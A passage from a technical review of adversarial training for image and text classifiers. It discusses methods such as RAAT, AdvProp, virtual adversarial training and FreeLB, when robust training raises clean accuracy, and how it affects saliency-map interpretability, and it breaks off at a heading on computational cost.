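Wang, Ye and colleagues call a training image a boundary sample if the network classifies it correctly but a perturbation of 0.8/255, one tenth of the usual budget, can change its prediction. When they reduced the perturbations on these images while training ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, robust accuracy hardly changed, while clean accuracy depended on how much perturbation was left. Reducing the perturbations on the other images made the network much less robust.

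RAAT therefore uses a smaller, fixed perturbation for boundary samples. It also makes two variants of each training image with ordinary data augmentation, such as cropping or flipping, then attacks both and blends the results. A second loss term trains the model to match its prediction on this blend to the same blend of its predictions on the unattacked variants.

Wang and colleagues call their goal "robust alignment", meaning that the network's internal features should change in proportion to a perturbation as long as the predicted label stays the same. The added term fits this goal only loosely, because it compares predictions on attacked images with those on unattacked ones and so penalises even a perfectly proportional change in the output.

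The main experiments keep the architecture, data and attack fixed, and the results are averages over three runs. The table lists clean accuracy, then accuracy under AutoAttack. Cons-AT is an earlier method that trains a model to make consistent predictions on two attacked variants of an image.

| Dataset and network | PGD training | Cons-AT | RAAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 82.9% / 46.7% | 83.4% / 47.7% | 83.7% / 47.9% |
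| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28-10 | 87.5% / 51.0% | 86.9% / 50.8% | 87.5% / 51.8% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 56.6% / 25.0% | 58.5% / 25.4% | 58.5% / 25.7% |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet-28-10 | 60.0% / 27.3% | 60.8% / 27.7% | 59.9% / 27.8% |
| Tiny-ImageNet, ResNet-18 | 46.3% / 17.1% | 46.5% / 17.6% | 46.8% / 17.9% |
| Tiny-ImageNet, WideResNet-28-10 | 47.8% / 20.0% | 50.1% / 20.6% | 49.3% / 21.3% |

RAAT usually improves both clean and robust accuracy compared with PGD training, rather than trading one for the other. Its advantage over Cons-AT is smaller. On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, RAAT is ahead by about 0.3 points in clean accuracy and 0.2 in robust accuracy, which is roughly the variation between runs. On the larger network, Cons-AT has higher clean accuracy on CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet.

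Wang and colleagues also added their method to ReBAT, a stronger training method from 2023. On CIFAR-10, clean accuracy rose from 82.1% to 82.8% and robust accuracy from 50.7% to 51.7%. On CIFAR-100, clean accuracy rose by 0.8 points and robust accuracy by 0.5. Their wider comparison with eleven methods is less reliable because many of its figures come from earlier papers with different training setups.

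These improvements are small compared with the total loss of clean accuracy. Depending on the training recipe, a standard ResNet-18 correctly classifies 93% to 95% of CIFAR-10 test images, about ten percentage points more than RAAT.

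## When does adversarial training improve accuracy on ordinary inputs?

Robust training usually lowers clean accuracy, but training on perturbed inputs has raised it for handwritten digits with few examples, rotated photographs, large ImageNet networks, text classification, and image tasks with few labels. Most of the gains are small, and many of the experiments did not test whether the network also became harder to attack.

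### Adversarial training as augmentation and as regularisation

Data augmentation adds altered copies of training examples, such as mirror images of photographs, and keeps their labels. Tsipras and colleagues describe a popular view that adversarial training is the "ultimate" form of augmentation, because it picks the permitted alteration that the model currently handles worst. Both methods teach the model an invariance, meaning that its answer should not depend on the alteration. This improves accuracy on ordinary inputs if a good ordinary classifier needs that invariance too.

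Adversarial training also acts as a regulariser, meaning that it discourages a model from fitting chance patterns in its training data. For a linear classifier under an ℓ∞ budget of ε, it lowers every score by ε times the sum of the weights' absolute values. A weight is then worth keeping only if its feature is informative enough to make up for the reduction.

A small example shows how adversarial training can help or hurt accuracy on ordinary inputs. Suppose one feature has mean 2y, a hundred others have mean 0.1y, and all have variance 1. A standard learner estimates each mean from the training examples and uses the estimates as weights. A robust learner with ε = 1 applies the rule of Bhagoji and colleagues to the same estimates, shrinking each toward zero by 1 and stopping at zero. Almost all the weights become zero except the strong feature's.

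| Training examples | Standard risk, standard learner | Standard risk, robust learner |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | about 10% | 2.3% |
| 80 | 2.3% | 2.3% |
| 1,000 | 1.3% | 2.3% |

Dropping the weak features removes noise when there are 10 training examples, because their weights are mostly due to chance. With 1,000 examples, the weights reflect a real signal, and dropping the features lowers accuracy by a percentage point.

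### Does more data turn the gain into a loss?

Tsipras and colleagues found the same pattern in neural networks when they varied the size of the training set. With few examples, adversarial training raised clean accuracy, but the gain shrank as they added data and eventually became a loss. The benefit was clearest on MNIST and weaker on CIFAR-10 and Restricted ImageNet, possibly because invariance to small-norm changes matters less for photographs.

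On the full MNIST dataset, adversarial training with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1 raised robust accuracy from 29.5% to 95.1% and clean accuracy from 99.31% to 99.36%. The clean gain amounts to five test images, so it is safer to say only that adversarial training did not reduce clean accuracy. At a budget of 0.3, clean accuracy fell to 97.4%. On the full CIFAR-10 dataset, every budget tested lowered clean accuracy.

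This seems to conflict with the results of Raghunathan and colleagues, who found that on CIFAR-10 the loss of clean accuracy shrank as the training set grew. The two experiments differ in several ways that could explain the discrepancy.

Whether adversarial training improves accuracy on ordinary inputs depends partly on the dataset. MNIST pixels are nearly all black or white, so a classifier that ignores small changes loses little information. Prach and Lampert showed that small variations in CIFAR-10 images carry a lot of information about the class. Learning to classify without that information is hardest when there are few training examples.

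The perturbation budgets also differ. Raghunathan and colleagues used 1/255 and 2/255 because their network was too small to fit the training images under stronger attacks. Tsipras and colleagues used 4/255 as their default for CIFAR-10, with a different network. If a network can't fit a large training set under attack, more data may not close the gap in clean accuracy.

The smallest subset that Raghunathan and colleagues used had 1,250 images. Adversarial training might still help below that size, where a standard network has few examples to learn from. As the number of training photographs grows, adversarial training could then first raise accuracy and later lower it, after which the loss could slowly shrink. That pattern would fit both sets of results, but it is a guess until someone trains one network at one budget across the whole range of sizes.

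### Rotations and translations

Raghunathan and colleagues found that training a CIFAR-10 network to withstand rotations and shifts raised both its clean and its robust accuracy. They rotated the training images by up to 30 degrees and shifted them by up to about 10% of their size. In their "worst-of-10" training, they drew ten random transformations of each image and trained on the one the network handled worst. For comparison, they also trained on a single random transformation of each image. The test-time attack tries every combination of 31 angles and 25 shifts.

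| Training method | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 94.6% | 0.2% |
| One random transformation | 95.1% | 67.7% |
| Worst of 10 | 95.0% | 73.9% |
| Robust self-training, one random transformation | 95.8% | 70.9% |
| Robust self-training, worst of 10 | 95.8% | 75.1% |

Random transformations improve clean accuracy as much as adversarial ones do. The gain therefore seems to come from ordinary augmentation, while choosing the worst transformation adds only robustness. Self-training also used extra unlabelled images, which probably account for much of its further gain.

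Invariance to small rotations suits image classification because ordinary test sets contain slightly tilted dogs, which should still be classified as dogs. The pixel-by-pixel changes of an ℓ∞ attack seldom occur in photographs, so learning to resist them helps less on ordinary images.

Even so, robust self-training also raised clean accuracy for very small ℓ∞ perturbations. At 1/255, the same kind of network reached 95.6% clean accuracy with robust self-training, 94.6% with standard training, and 94.2% with adversarial training without the unlabelled images. Robust self-training gave 88.7% robust accuracy, about three points above plain adversarial training.

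### AdvProp and separate normalisation statistics

In *Adversarial Examples Improve Image Recognition*, Xie, Tan and colleagues (2019) used adversarial training purely to raise accuracy on ordinary images. They suspected that earlier attempts had failed on large datasets because of batch normalisation, a common layer that rescales each feature using its mean and variance across a batch of images.

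Clean and perturbed images produce different feature values. Suppose a feature has variance 1 on both, but its mean is 0 on clean images and 1 on perturbed ones. A batch with equal numbers of each has mean 0.5 and variance 1.25, which describes neither group. Xie and colleagues' method, AdvProp, therefore gives the network a second, auxiliary set of normalisation layers. Each training step works as follows:

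1. Run PGD on a batch of clean images, using the auxiliary layers.
2. Compute the loss on the clean images with the main layers, and the loss on the perturbed images with the auxiliary layers.
3. Update the network to lower the sum of the two losses. All the other layers are shared.

The auxiliary normalisation layers are discarded after training. The table gives clean ImageNet accuracy for models trained with a perturbation budget of 4/255. The middle column shows the ablation, trained on the same mixture of images with a single set of normalisation layers.

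| Network | Standard training | Mixture, shared layers | AdvProp |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.7% | 73.5% | 77.1% |
| ResNet-152 | 79.0% | 77.0% | 79.8% |
| ResNet-200 | 79.3% | 77.9% | 80.1% |
| EfficientNet-B7 | 84.5% | 85.1% | 85.2% |

Separate normalisation turns the ResNets' loss of accuracy into a gain. It makes little difference for EfficientNet-B7, the largest standard EfficientNet, because training on the mixture already beats standard training without it. Xie and colleagues suggest that more powerful networks represent clean and perturbed images more alike. But ResNet-200 is also large and still loses accuracy with shared normalisation layers, so they acknowledge that architecture probably also matters.

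The best budget depends on the size of the network. EfficientNet-B0, the smallest, improved from 77.3% to 77.6% with a budget of 1/255 but fell to 77.1% with 4/255. B7 gained from stronger attacks, reaching 85.2% at 4/255 and 85.3% at 6/255. Xie and colleagues chose the budget for their headline results on the same validation images that they used to report accuracy, which slightly overstates the method's accuracy. This can't explain B7's gain, because adversarial training beat standard training by at least half a point at every budget tried. *Fast AdvProp* (2022), a later paper on speeding up the method, reports a gain of 0.8 points for ResNet-50 in its own re-implementation of the original method.

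AdvProp helps more on unusual images. With B7, accuracy rose from 37.7% to 44.7% on ImageNet-A, a set of difficult natural photographs, and from 21.8% to 26.6% on Stylized-ImageNet, which replaces objects' textures but keeps their shapes. Neither test involves an adversary. Xie and colleagues do not report accuracy under attack, and the finished network uses normalisation statistics from clean images alone, so its clean accuracy is not evidence of robustness to attack.

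### Virtual adversarial training with few labels

Adversarial training normally needs a label for each image, because the attack tries to increase the loss on the correct answer. Miyato, Maeda and colleagues (2017), in *Virtual Adversarial Training*, removed this requirement by attacking the model's own prediction. Their objective is

loss on labelled inputs + α · average over all inputs of max over ‖r‖₂ ≤ ε of D(p(·|x), p(·|x + r)),

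where p(·|x) is the model's list of class probabilities for x and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The second term resembles the one in TRADES, which came later. It penalises the model wherever a small perturbation changes its prediction, so training pushes the decision boundary away from regions that contain many inputs. If inputs in the same cluster usually share a class, a few labels are then enough to classify whole clusters.

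The gradient at r = 0 is zero, as in TRADES, so it doesn't show which direction is worst. For small r, the divergence is approximately ½rᵀHr, where H is the matrix of its second derivatives. The worst perturbation therefore lies along the eigenvector of H with the largest eigenvalue. To approximate this eigenvector, Miyato and colleagues take a tiny step in a random direction, compute the gradient there and rescale it to length ε. Repeating this brings the result closer to the eigenvector, but one round was enough in practice.

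The table gives their test error rates on ordinary images. "Random" uses the same penalty with a random r.

| Dataset | Labelled images | No penalty | Random | Virtual adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 60,000 | 1.11% | 0.84% | 0.64% |
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 6.67% | 6.30% | 5.81% |
| MNIST | 100 | not given | 6.81% | 1.36% |
| SVHN | 1,000 | not given | 8.41% | 6.83% |
| CIFAR-10 | 4,000 | not given | 18.56% | 14.87% |

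Perturbing inputs in the adversarial direction improves clean accuracy here, unlike with rotations. The gain is by far the largest on MNIST with only 100 labels. A random perturbation is spread over thousands of directions, most of which hardly affect the prediction.

Miyato and colleagues improved clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 with all 50,000 labels, while Tsipras and colleagues saw only losses on that dataset. The difference may be explained by how Miyato and colleagues trained: they tuned ε for clean accuracy and kept the ordinary loss on unperturbed images. Raghunathan and colleagues tested an extension of virtual adversarial training at 8/255, and it lowered clean accuracy. On MNIST, virtual adversarial training made predictions more stable under small perturbations, which is a form of robustness but not the same as accuracy under a strong attack such as AutoAttack.

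### Perturbed word embeddings

Replacing even one word can reverse the meaning of a sentence, so text has no direct equivalent of a small change to a pixel. But language models first convert each word or part of a word into a list of numbers called an embedding, and these numbers can change slightly. *FreeLB* (Zhu, Cheng and colleagues, 2019) perturbed the embeddings while fine-tuning language models, or training them further on a specific task. FreeLB takes several PGD steps, averages the parameter gradients from all of them, and then updates the model once, so the model in effect trains on several perturbed versions of each text at different distances from the original.

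BERT-base's average score on GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tasks, rose from 78.3 to 79.4. The table shows median results on development data for RoBERTa-large, a stronger model.

| Task | Standard fine-tuning | FreeLB |
|---|---|---|
| RTE (does one text imply another?) | 85.6 | 88.1 |
| CoLA (is a sentence grammatical?) | 67.6 | 71.1 |
| MRPC (do two sentences mean the same?) | 90.7 | 91.4 |
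| QQP (are two questions duplicates?) | 92.2 | 92.6 |

The gains are largest on RTE and CoLA, which have small training sets, and smallest on QQP, which has 364,000 training examples. Results on the small tasks are also noisy, and on RTE they varied by more than a point between runs that differed only in their random seed. On MRPC, BERT-base did slightly worse with FreeLB on the official test.

Zhu and colleagues also measured how much the loss could rise near texts that all their models classified correctly. The median worst increase on CoLA was 0.00014 with FreeLB, compared with 0.00061 after standard fine-tuning. This shows better robustness, but only to changes in the embeddings. Real word substitutions can exceed the limit set on those changes, so an adversary who changes embeddings within the limit is not strictly stronger than one who changes words, contrary to what Zhu and colleagues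 argue. Suppose a text has 50 words whose embeddings all have the same length. Replacing one word with another whose embedding is at right angles to it moves the input by 20% of its total length, whereas Zhu and colleagues used a limit of 1% in one of their checks.

A more recent comparison, in *HABIB_TAZ at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026), suggests that gentler methods can give the same benefit. The paper describes a system for judging logical arguments. The system's smaller model got the same competition score, 57.53, with FreeLB as with a penalty for inconsistent predictions, which needs less computation. The developers dropped FreeLB from the larger model because of the computation it required.

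### Transfer from robust ImageNet models

Adversarial training can also improve accuracy on a dataset other than the one used for that training. In transfer learning, one trains a network on a large dataset and adapts it to a smaller one. Salman, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?*, compared standard and robust ImageNet networks on 12 such tasks. They either froze the network and trained a linear classifier on the features from its last hidden layer, or fine-tuned the whole network.

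| Target dataset | Standard, frozen | Robust, frozen | Standard, fine-tuned | Robust, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 81.3% | 95.5% | 97.7% | 98.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | 60.1% | 81.2% | 86.2% | 89.2% |
| Average of all 12 | 68.5% | 73.6% | 86.6% | 87.3% |

With frozen networks, the robust ones were more accurate on all 12 datasets, although by less than a quarter of a percentage point on three of them. With fine-tuning, their average advantage shrank to about three quarters of a point, and the standard network was slightly more accurate on two datasets. Robust networks also worked better as the starting point for detecting and outlining objects in photographs.

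The robust networks did better even though they were less accurate on ImageNet. Salman and colleagues propose that accuracy and robustness on ImageNet each help transfer. Among networks trained at the same ℓ2 budget of 3, those with higher ImageNet accuracy did better on CIFAR-10, which is consistent with this proposal.

The best perturbation budget for ImageNet training was 3 for CIFAR-10 and 1 for CIFAR-100, but roughly a tenth as large for most other datasets. Salman and colleagues think the best budget depends on how fine the relevant details are. CIFAR images are tiny, so enlarging them to ImageNet size spreads each pixel over many and makes the differences between classes large compared with the budget. When they shrank the other datasets to CIFAR size and enlarged them again, larger budgets worked well for those too.

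The robust networks had an advantage in these comparisons because Salman and colleagues could choose among several budgets for each dataset. That might explain the near-ties but not the gains of 14 and 21 points on the CIFAR datasets. Salman and colleagues measured only clean accuracy on the new tasks, so the results don't show whether the adapted networks kept any of their robustness.

### What the successful cases have in common

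Most of these methods keep ordinary inputs in training. When Xie and colleagues trained EfficientNet-B3 only on perturbed images, its accuracy was 78.2%, compared with 81.7% for standard training. Finishing the training on clean images raised it to 81.5%, and the same schedule made EfficientNet-B7 0.3 points more accurate than standard training did. FreeLB is an exception because it trains only on perturbed embeddings, but its perturbations are small.

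Improving clean accuracy also usually requires a smaller perturbation budget than protection would. Weaker attacks help clean accuracy even when the goal is robustness. The survey by Bai and colleagues describes methods that start with weak attacks and strengthen them during training, or that stop each attack near the decision boundary. These methods give better clean accuracy than plain PGD training, but not necessarily better than standard training.

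Gains are also larger when a model would otherwise overfit because it has few labels or is large for its dataset. AdvProp fits this pattern even on ImageNet, which has over a million training images. It added at most 0.4 percentage points of accuracy for EfficientNets smaller than B4 and at least 0.6 for those larger than B4.

Adversarial training improves accuracy on ordinary inputs only if the invariance it produces suits the task on which accuracy is measured. Robust ImageNet features are insensitive to fine detail, which lowers accuracy on ImageNet but raises it on enlarged CIFAR images, where fine detail is of little use for identifying the class.

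## Does adversarial training make a model easier to explain?

Adversarial training makes the usual visual explanations of an image classifier look more sensible, and in several tests it also makes them more accurate. An explanation that highlights a dog looks sensible, but it is inaccurate if the classifier relied on the grass behind the dog. Neither improvement shows that people get better at predicting the classifier's labels, because even an accurate explanation may not help them guess the label for a new photograph.

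Most of this research is about input gradients, which measure how much a small change to each pixel would change a classifier's loss or score. An input gradient displayed as an image is called a saliency map.

### What the gradients look like

Tsipras and colleagues plotted the loss gradients of standard and adversarially trained networks for MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Restricted ImageNet. The standard networks' gradients looked like noise, while the adversarially trained networks' gradients followed edges and other visible parts of the object, with no processing beyond rescaling and clipping extreme values.

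They also let PGD make much larger perturbations than in training, so that it could change an image visibly. Attacks on a standard network produced a noisy version of the original picture, while attacks on a robust network often produced something that looked like a member of another class. This also suggests that the robust networks' resistance to attack is not merely due to useless gradients, which made some earlier defences look stronger than they were.

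The evidence here consists of example pictures, and Tsipras and colleagues call their experiments exploratory. Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019), in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, found the same effect in networks made robust by randomized smoothing instead of adversarial training. Changing an image to raise the score of a chosen class produced recognisable features of that class.

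### Reconstructing an image from its representation

A network's last hidden layer turns each image into a list of numbers, called its representation, and the final layer computes the class scores from it. In *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019) tested whether images with similar representations also look similar. They used gradient descent to change a source image until its representation was as close as possible to that of a target image.

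Engstrom and colleagues altered a source image to make its representation match that of a target image. With a standard ResNet-50, the altered image had nearly the same representation as the target but still looked like the source. With a network adversarially trained at an ℓ2 budget of 3, it looked like the target, even when the starting point was random noise or the target belonged to a class absent from the training data. When they limited how much the source could change, they could not match the target's representation closely in the robust network until the limit was far larger than the training budget.

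They then changed images to increase a single number in the representation. In the robust network, this produced recognisable patterns such as stripes, and increasing the same number produced the same pattern from different starting images. The test images with the highest values of that number also contained the pattern. In the standard network, the results were mostly meaningless to people. Other researchers get better pictures from standard networks by adding constraints that favour natural-looking images, but it is then hard to tell what comes from the network and what from the constraints.

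Inversion shows what information about an image the representation keeps, but not which parts of that information determine the model's answer, because the final layer may give some of the representation's numbers almost no weight.

### The penalty on large gradients

One reason why robust training changes the gradients is that it makes large ones costly. Suggala and colleagues proved this for the logistic loss and a classifier that predicts the sign of a score f(x). Their Theorem 9 concerns the usual label-based definition, and its bound is

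extra loss from perturbations ≤ ε · E[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of ‖∇f(x + δ)‖_dual ].

The proof has two steps. First, moving an input by at most ε changes the score by at most ε times the largest dual norm of the score's gradient along the way. Second, the logistic loss never changes faster than the score, so the same bound applies to the loss.

For a linear classifier, the gradient is the list of weights w, and the upper bound becomes ε‖w‖_dual. Suggala and colleagues also proved a lower bound of half the standard risk times ε‖w‖_dual for linear classifiers. The lower bound holds because the logistic loss has a slope of at least one half on every misclassified input. At a standard risk of 10%, the extra loss is between 0.05 and 1 times ε‖w‖_dual. Other classifiers have only the upper bound, so small gradients are enough to keep the extra loss low, but the theorem does not prove that they are necessary.

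Theorem 8 covers the definition of adversarial risk that Suggala and colleagues prefer, which ignores perturbations that change the reference classifier's answer. Under this definition, the extra loss is also at most twice the largest difference between f and the reference. A classifier that stays close to the reference can therefore have large gradients and still have a low adversarial risk.

The overall size of the gradient can't explain why the maps look better, because researchers rescale the maps before displaying them. The maps look better because, as with the weights of a linear classifier, training keeps sensitivity to a pixel only where it lowers the loss by more than the penalty it adds, which removes much of the speckle.

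### Predictive patterns that people cannot see

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue that much of the speckle in a standard network's gradient reflects real patterns in the data that people do not notice. They define a feature as any function from the input to a number, and call it useful if it correlates with the label. It is robustly useful if it still correlates with the label after the worst allowed perturbation. A useful feature that fails this test is non-robust, like the weak features in the earlier model by Tsipras and colleagues.

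To find out whether ordinary datasets contain such features, they built a training set that looks mislabelled:

1. Train a standard network on the original images.
2. Choose a new label for each training image.
3. Perturb the image within a small ℓ2 budget (0.5 for CIFAR-10) so that the network gives it the new label.
4. Train a second network from scratch on the perturbed images with their new labels.
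5. Test the second network on ordinary images with their correct labels.

The new labels were either random or shifted by one class, so that every cat, for example, became a "deer".

| Training data | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed images, random new labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed images, labels shifted by one class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

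Guessing would give 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10. With random labels, the perturbations might have added faint visible traces of the new class, and Ilyas and colleagues cite an analysis that attributes a small part of the accuracy to these traces. The shifted labels are stronger evidence, because a network that learned from the visible animals would label every test cat a deer and get every test image wrong. Instead, the network gave the correct label to 43.7% of the test images and the shifted label to 16.2%.

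A control experiment used a robust network, whose predictions are hard to change with such small perturbations, to make the perturbations. The second network, trained on the resulting images, gave the correct label 5.8% of the time and the shifted label 65.5% of the time, so it had learned mainly from what was visible.

They also tried to remove the non-robust features. For each CIFAR-10 training image, they started from an unrelated image and changed it until its representation in a robust network matched the original's, much as in the inversion experiments. They then trained a model on the rebuilt images using ordinary training.

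| Training method and data | Clean accuracy | Robust, ℓ2 0.25 | Robust, ℓ2 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, original images | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, original images | 90.8% | 82.5% | 70.9% |
| Standard, rebuilt with a robust network | 85.4% | 48.2% | 21.9% |
| Standard, rebuilt with a standard network | 87.7% | 0.8% | 0.0% |

Standard training produced a fairly robust network when the data contained mostly robust features, so the vulnerability is partly a property of the data. It can also have other causes. Ilyas and colleagues note that Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples that contain no useful non-robust features. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) proposes a different cause in its title. In superposition, a network represents more features than a layer has neurons, so the features overlap.

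If a standard network relies on patterns that people can't recognise, a correct explanation of its answers has to include those patterns and will look like noise. Ilyas and colleagues conclude that methods that clean up the maps of such a network hide part of what it uses. Getting explanations that are both correct and understandable requires changing the training.

They also show how robust training turns the gradient towards the visible difference between the classes. Their example has two Gaussian classes with means μ and −μ and covariance matrix Σ, for which the Bayes classifier's gradient is Σ⁻¹μ. Under a small ℓ2 budget, robust training learns the same means but replaces Σ with

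½Σ + (1/λ)I + √(Σ/λ + ¼Σ²),

where I is the identity matrix and 1/λ tends to grow with the budget.

Suppose one feature has mean 1 and standard deviation 1 in class +1, and an independent feature has mean 0.1 and standard deviation 0.1. Both are equally informative, but the Bayes classifier is ten times as sensitive to the smaller one, and its gradient is at 79° to the line between the class means. With 1/λ = 0.1, the robust classifier is about equally sensitive to both, and the angle falls to 35°. The standard risk rises from 7.9% to 13.9% because the classifier now underuses the smaller feature. The theorem shows only that the worst possible angle improves, so the angle for a particular pair of classes may not.

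### Do clearer maps mark the right pixels?

Etmann, Lunz and colleagues put a number on the visual impression in *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability* (2019). They define the alignment between an image x and the gradient of the predicted class's score as

α(x) = |x·∇f(x)| / ‖∇f(x)‖,

which is the length of the image times the cosine of the angle between image and gradient, ignoring its sign. For a linear classifier with score w·x, this is exactly the distance from x to the decision boundary. A more robust linear classifier therefore has gradients that look more like its inputs. Constant terms in the score break the equality, and so does the curvature of a deep network.

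They trained 16 MNIST networks and a series of ImageNet networks using increasingly strong penalties on the input gradient rather than adversarial training. On ImageNet, the median alignment rose steadily with the median distance to the boundary. On MNIST, it rose and then levelled off. Across images within a single network, alignment and distance were closely related on MNIST but showed no visible correlation on ImageNet. A clear map of one photograph therefore doesn't indicate that the network's answer for it is hard to change.

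Alignment is also not the same as a correct explanation. For example, the gradient of the score ½‖x‖² is the image itself, so its alignment is perfect, but the score measures only total brightness. On MNIST, a map may correctly mark a place where the absence of a stroke matters, but this doesn't raise alignment because black pixels add nothing to x·∇f(x). Etmann and colleagues themselves warn against equating alignment with interpretability.

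In *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021) tested whether the pixels with large gradients are the informative ones. They ranked each image's pixels by gradient size and made two new datasets, one keeping only the top k% of pixels and the other only the bottom k%, with all other pixels set to zero. They then trained a new network on each dataset and subtracted the bottom-k% network's accuracy from the top-k% network's. A random ranking gives a difference of zero on average.

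For standard ResNets on CIFAR-10 and a ten-class version of ImageNet, the difference was negative whenever k was below 40%, so the pixels with the smallest gradients were more informative than those with the largest. Standard networks with two hidden layers did no better than a random ranking on Fashion MNIST for most values of k, but did better on SVHN. For adversarially trained networks, the difference was positive on all four datasets. On SVHN with 10% of the pixels, these networks scored roughly 10 to 30 percentage points higher than the standard ones.

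The new networks are trained from scratch on the remaining pixels, so this test shows which pixels carry information about the class, not which ones the original network used. Shah and colleagues therefore built a dataset, BlockMNIST, in which the relevant pixels are known. Each image has two blocks, one above the other in random order. One block contains a handwritten 0 or 1, which determines the class, and the other contains the same meaningless pattern in every image. Standard and robust networks both reached 99.99% accuracy, and blanking out the meaningless block almost never changed their answers.

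Both kinds of network therefore used only the digit, but the standard networks' gradients highlighted both blocks, while the robust networks' highlighted only the digit. When the digit was always in the top block, the standard networks' gradients were correct too. Shah and colleagues call the error "feature leakage", because the gradient for one image also marks places where the digit appears in other images.

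A smaller version of the problem shows how robust training can prevent leakage. The input is a list of ten numbers. One of the first five, chosen at random, is +1 or −1 and gives the class, and the rest are zero. Adding up the first five numbers classifies every input correctly, but the gradient is the same for all five positions. An ℓ∞ adversary that can change each number by up to 0.35 can shift the sum by 1.75 and reverse the answer. A robust classifier can instead ignore any value between −0.35 and 0.35 before adding. Small changes in the empty positions then have no effect, so the gradient marks only the position that gives the class. Shah and colleagues found this pattern in trained networks with one hidden layer. All of the networks had perfect test accuracy, so the better explanation did not reduce accuracy here.

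The standard gradient in these examples correctly gives the effect of a small change in each position. But it is misleading if someone takes it to show which parts of the current image the network relied on.

### Do robustness and aligned gradients imply each other?

*Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju, 2023) explains clear maps by distinguishing on-manifold from off-manifold perturbations. Under weak Gaussian noise, the average squared change in a model's score is proportional to the squared length of its gradient. If the noise is only off-manifold, the change is proportional to the squared length of the gradient's off-manifold part. Dividing the second change by the first gives the paper's Theorem 1, that a model is relatively insensitive to off-manifold noise exactly when its gradient lies mostly along the manifold.

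Robust training penalises sensitivity in every direction, but sensitivity reduces the ordinary loss only in directions where the data vary. Removing off-manifold sensitivity therefore increases that loss the least. In Suggala and colleagues' example of features that are always zero, a penalty on the gradient would remove the leftover random weights on those features, which appear as noise in a saliency map.

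Srinivas and colleagues also prove that a Bayes classifier's gradient contains only the "signal", meaning the parts of an image that carry information about the class. They found that the similarity between trained networks' gradients and those of a generative model correlates well with relative off-manifold robustness. But they only hypothesize that gradients look sensible to people exactly when they lie on the signal. This hypothesis can fail if the signal includes patterns that people don't see. In the two-feature example above, both features carry information about the class, but the Bayes classifier's gradient is far from the visible difference between the classes.

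A clear saliency map also does not guarantee robustness. In the earlier linear example with 10 informative features and 10,000 that are always zero, the informative features have weights of about 0.7 and the others have weights of 0.01. The informative features would be 70 times as bright in a saliency map, and 83% of the gradient's squared length lies on the manifold. Yet small off-manifold changes alone raised the error rate to 98.6%.

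In practice, though, training a network to have sensible gradients does make it more robust. Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2022), in *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, trained networks without perturbed images, adding a term to the ordinary loss that rewards the gradient of each class's score for pointing in a chosen direction. In the simplest versions, this direction leads from the image towards a representative of that class, such as the most similar training image or the average of the class's images, while in a more principled version it comes from a diffusion model.

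Ganz and colleagues report robustness comparable to adversarial training, and better results when data was scarce. Adding their term to PGD training and TRADES improved robustness by up to 2.24% against attacks seen in training and up to 5.25% against unseen ones. The term controls the gradient's direction but not its length, so it differs from the gradient penalty. But it applies to every class and every training image, which is a much stronger requirement than a clear map for the predicted class.

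### Which model does the explanation describe?

A robust network's gradients explain only that network, not the standard one it replaces. In Engstrom and colleagues' ImageNet experiments, the standard network had a clean accuracy of 76.1% and the robust one 57.9%. The standard network was therefore right and the robust one wrong on at least 18% of the test images, and on those images an explanation of the robust network's answer can't account for the standard network's. Anyone who wants the clearer explanations has to use the less accurate network.

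A smaller perturbation budget reduces the loss of clean accuracy. Ganz and colleagues cite a 2020 finding by Aggarwal and others that sensible gradients appear even in networks trained with small budgets, which lose little clean accuracy. Small budgets may also improve the gradients less, since Shah and colleagues found that larger budgets improved the ranking of pixels on all four datasets. Larger budgets eventually stop helping, because at a large enough budget a classifier that ignores its input has the lowest possible adversarial risk, and its gradient is zero everywhere. Srinivas and colleagues accordingly distinguish weak, "Bayes-aligned" and excessive robustness, which differ in both accuracy and gradient quality.

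How sensible a map looks is also a poor test of whether it is correct. Shah and colleagues note that randomising the network's weights or the training labels changes little in the maps from several popular methods designed to make them cleaner. Plain input gradients do change, so they pass this check.

*Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) describes a study that, unlike the experiments above, asked people to predict a network's answers, though without saliency maps. People saw adversarial images and chose the label they thought a computer would give. For most of the images, their accuracy was well above chance. People can therefore anticipate some errors that seem alien, but the study did not compare robust networks with standard ones.

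Clear saliency maps could mislead people about what a robust network will do. Tramèr and colleagues found that adversarially trained MNIST networks often keep their old answer after a small change that makes people read a different digit. Someone who sees the gradient follow a digit's strokes would probably expect the answer to change when the strokes do. Researchers could test this directly by showing people images with or without saliency maps, asking them to predict a network's answers on altered versions, and comparing how well they do for standard and robust networks.

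## What does adversarial training cost in computation, and how can the cost be cut?

Training against a ten-step attack takes roughly 8 to 11 times as much computation as ordinary training on the same images. Single-step attacks reduce this to about twice as much, and on CIFAR-10 the better single-step methods now lose only about half a percentage point of robust accuracy. The most robust networks still take far more computation to train, because they are also larger and are trained on many more images.

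### Counting the passes

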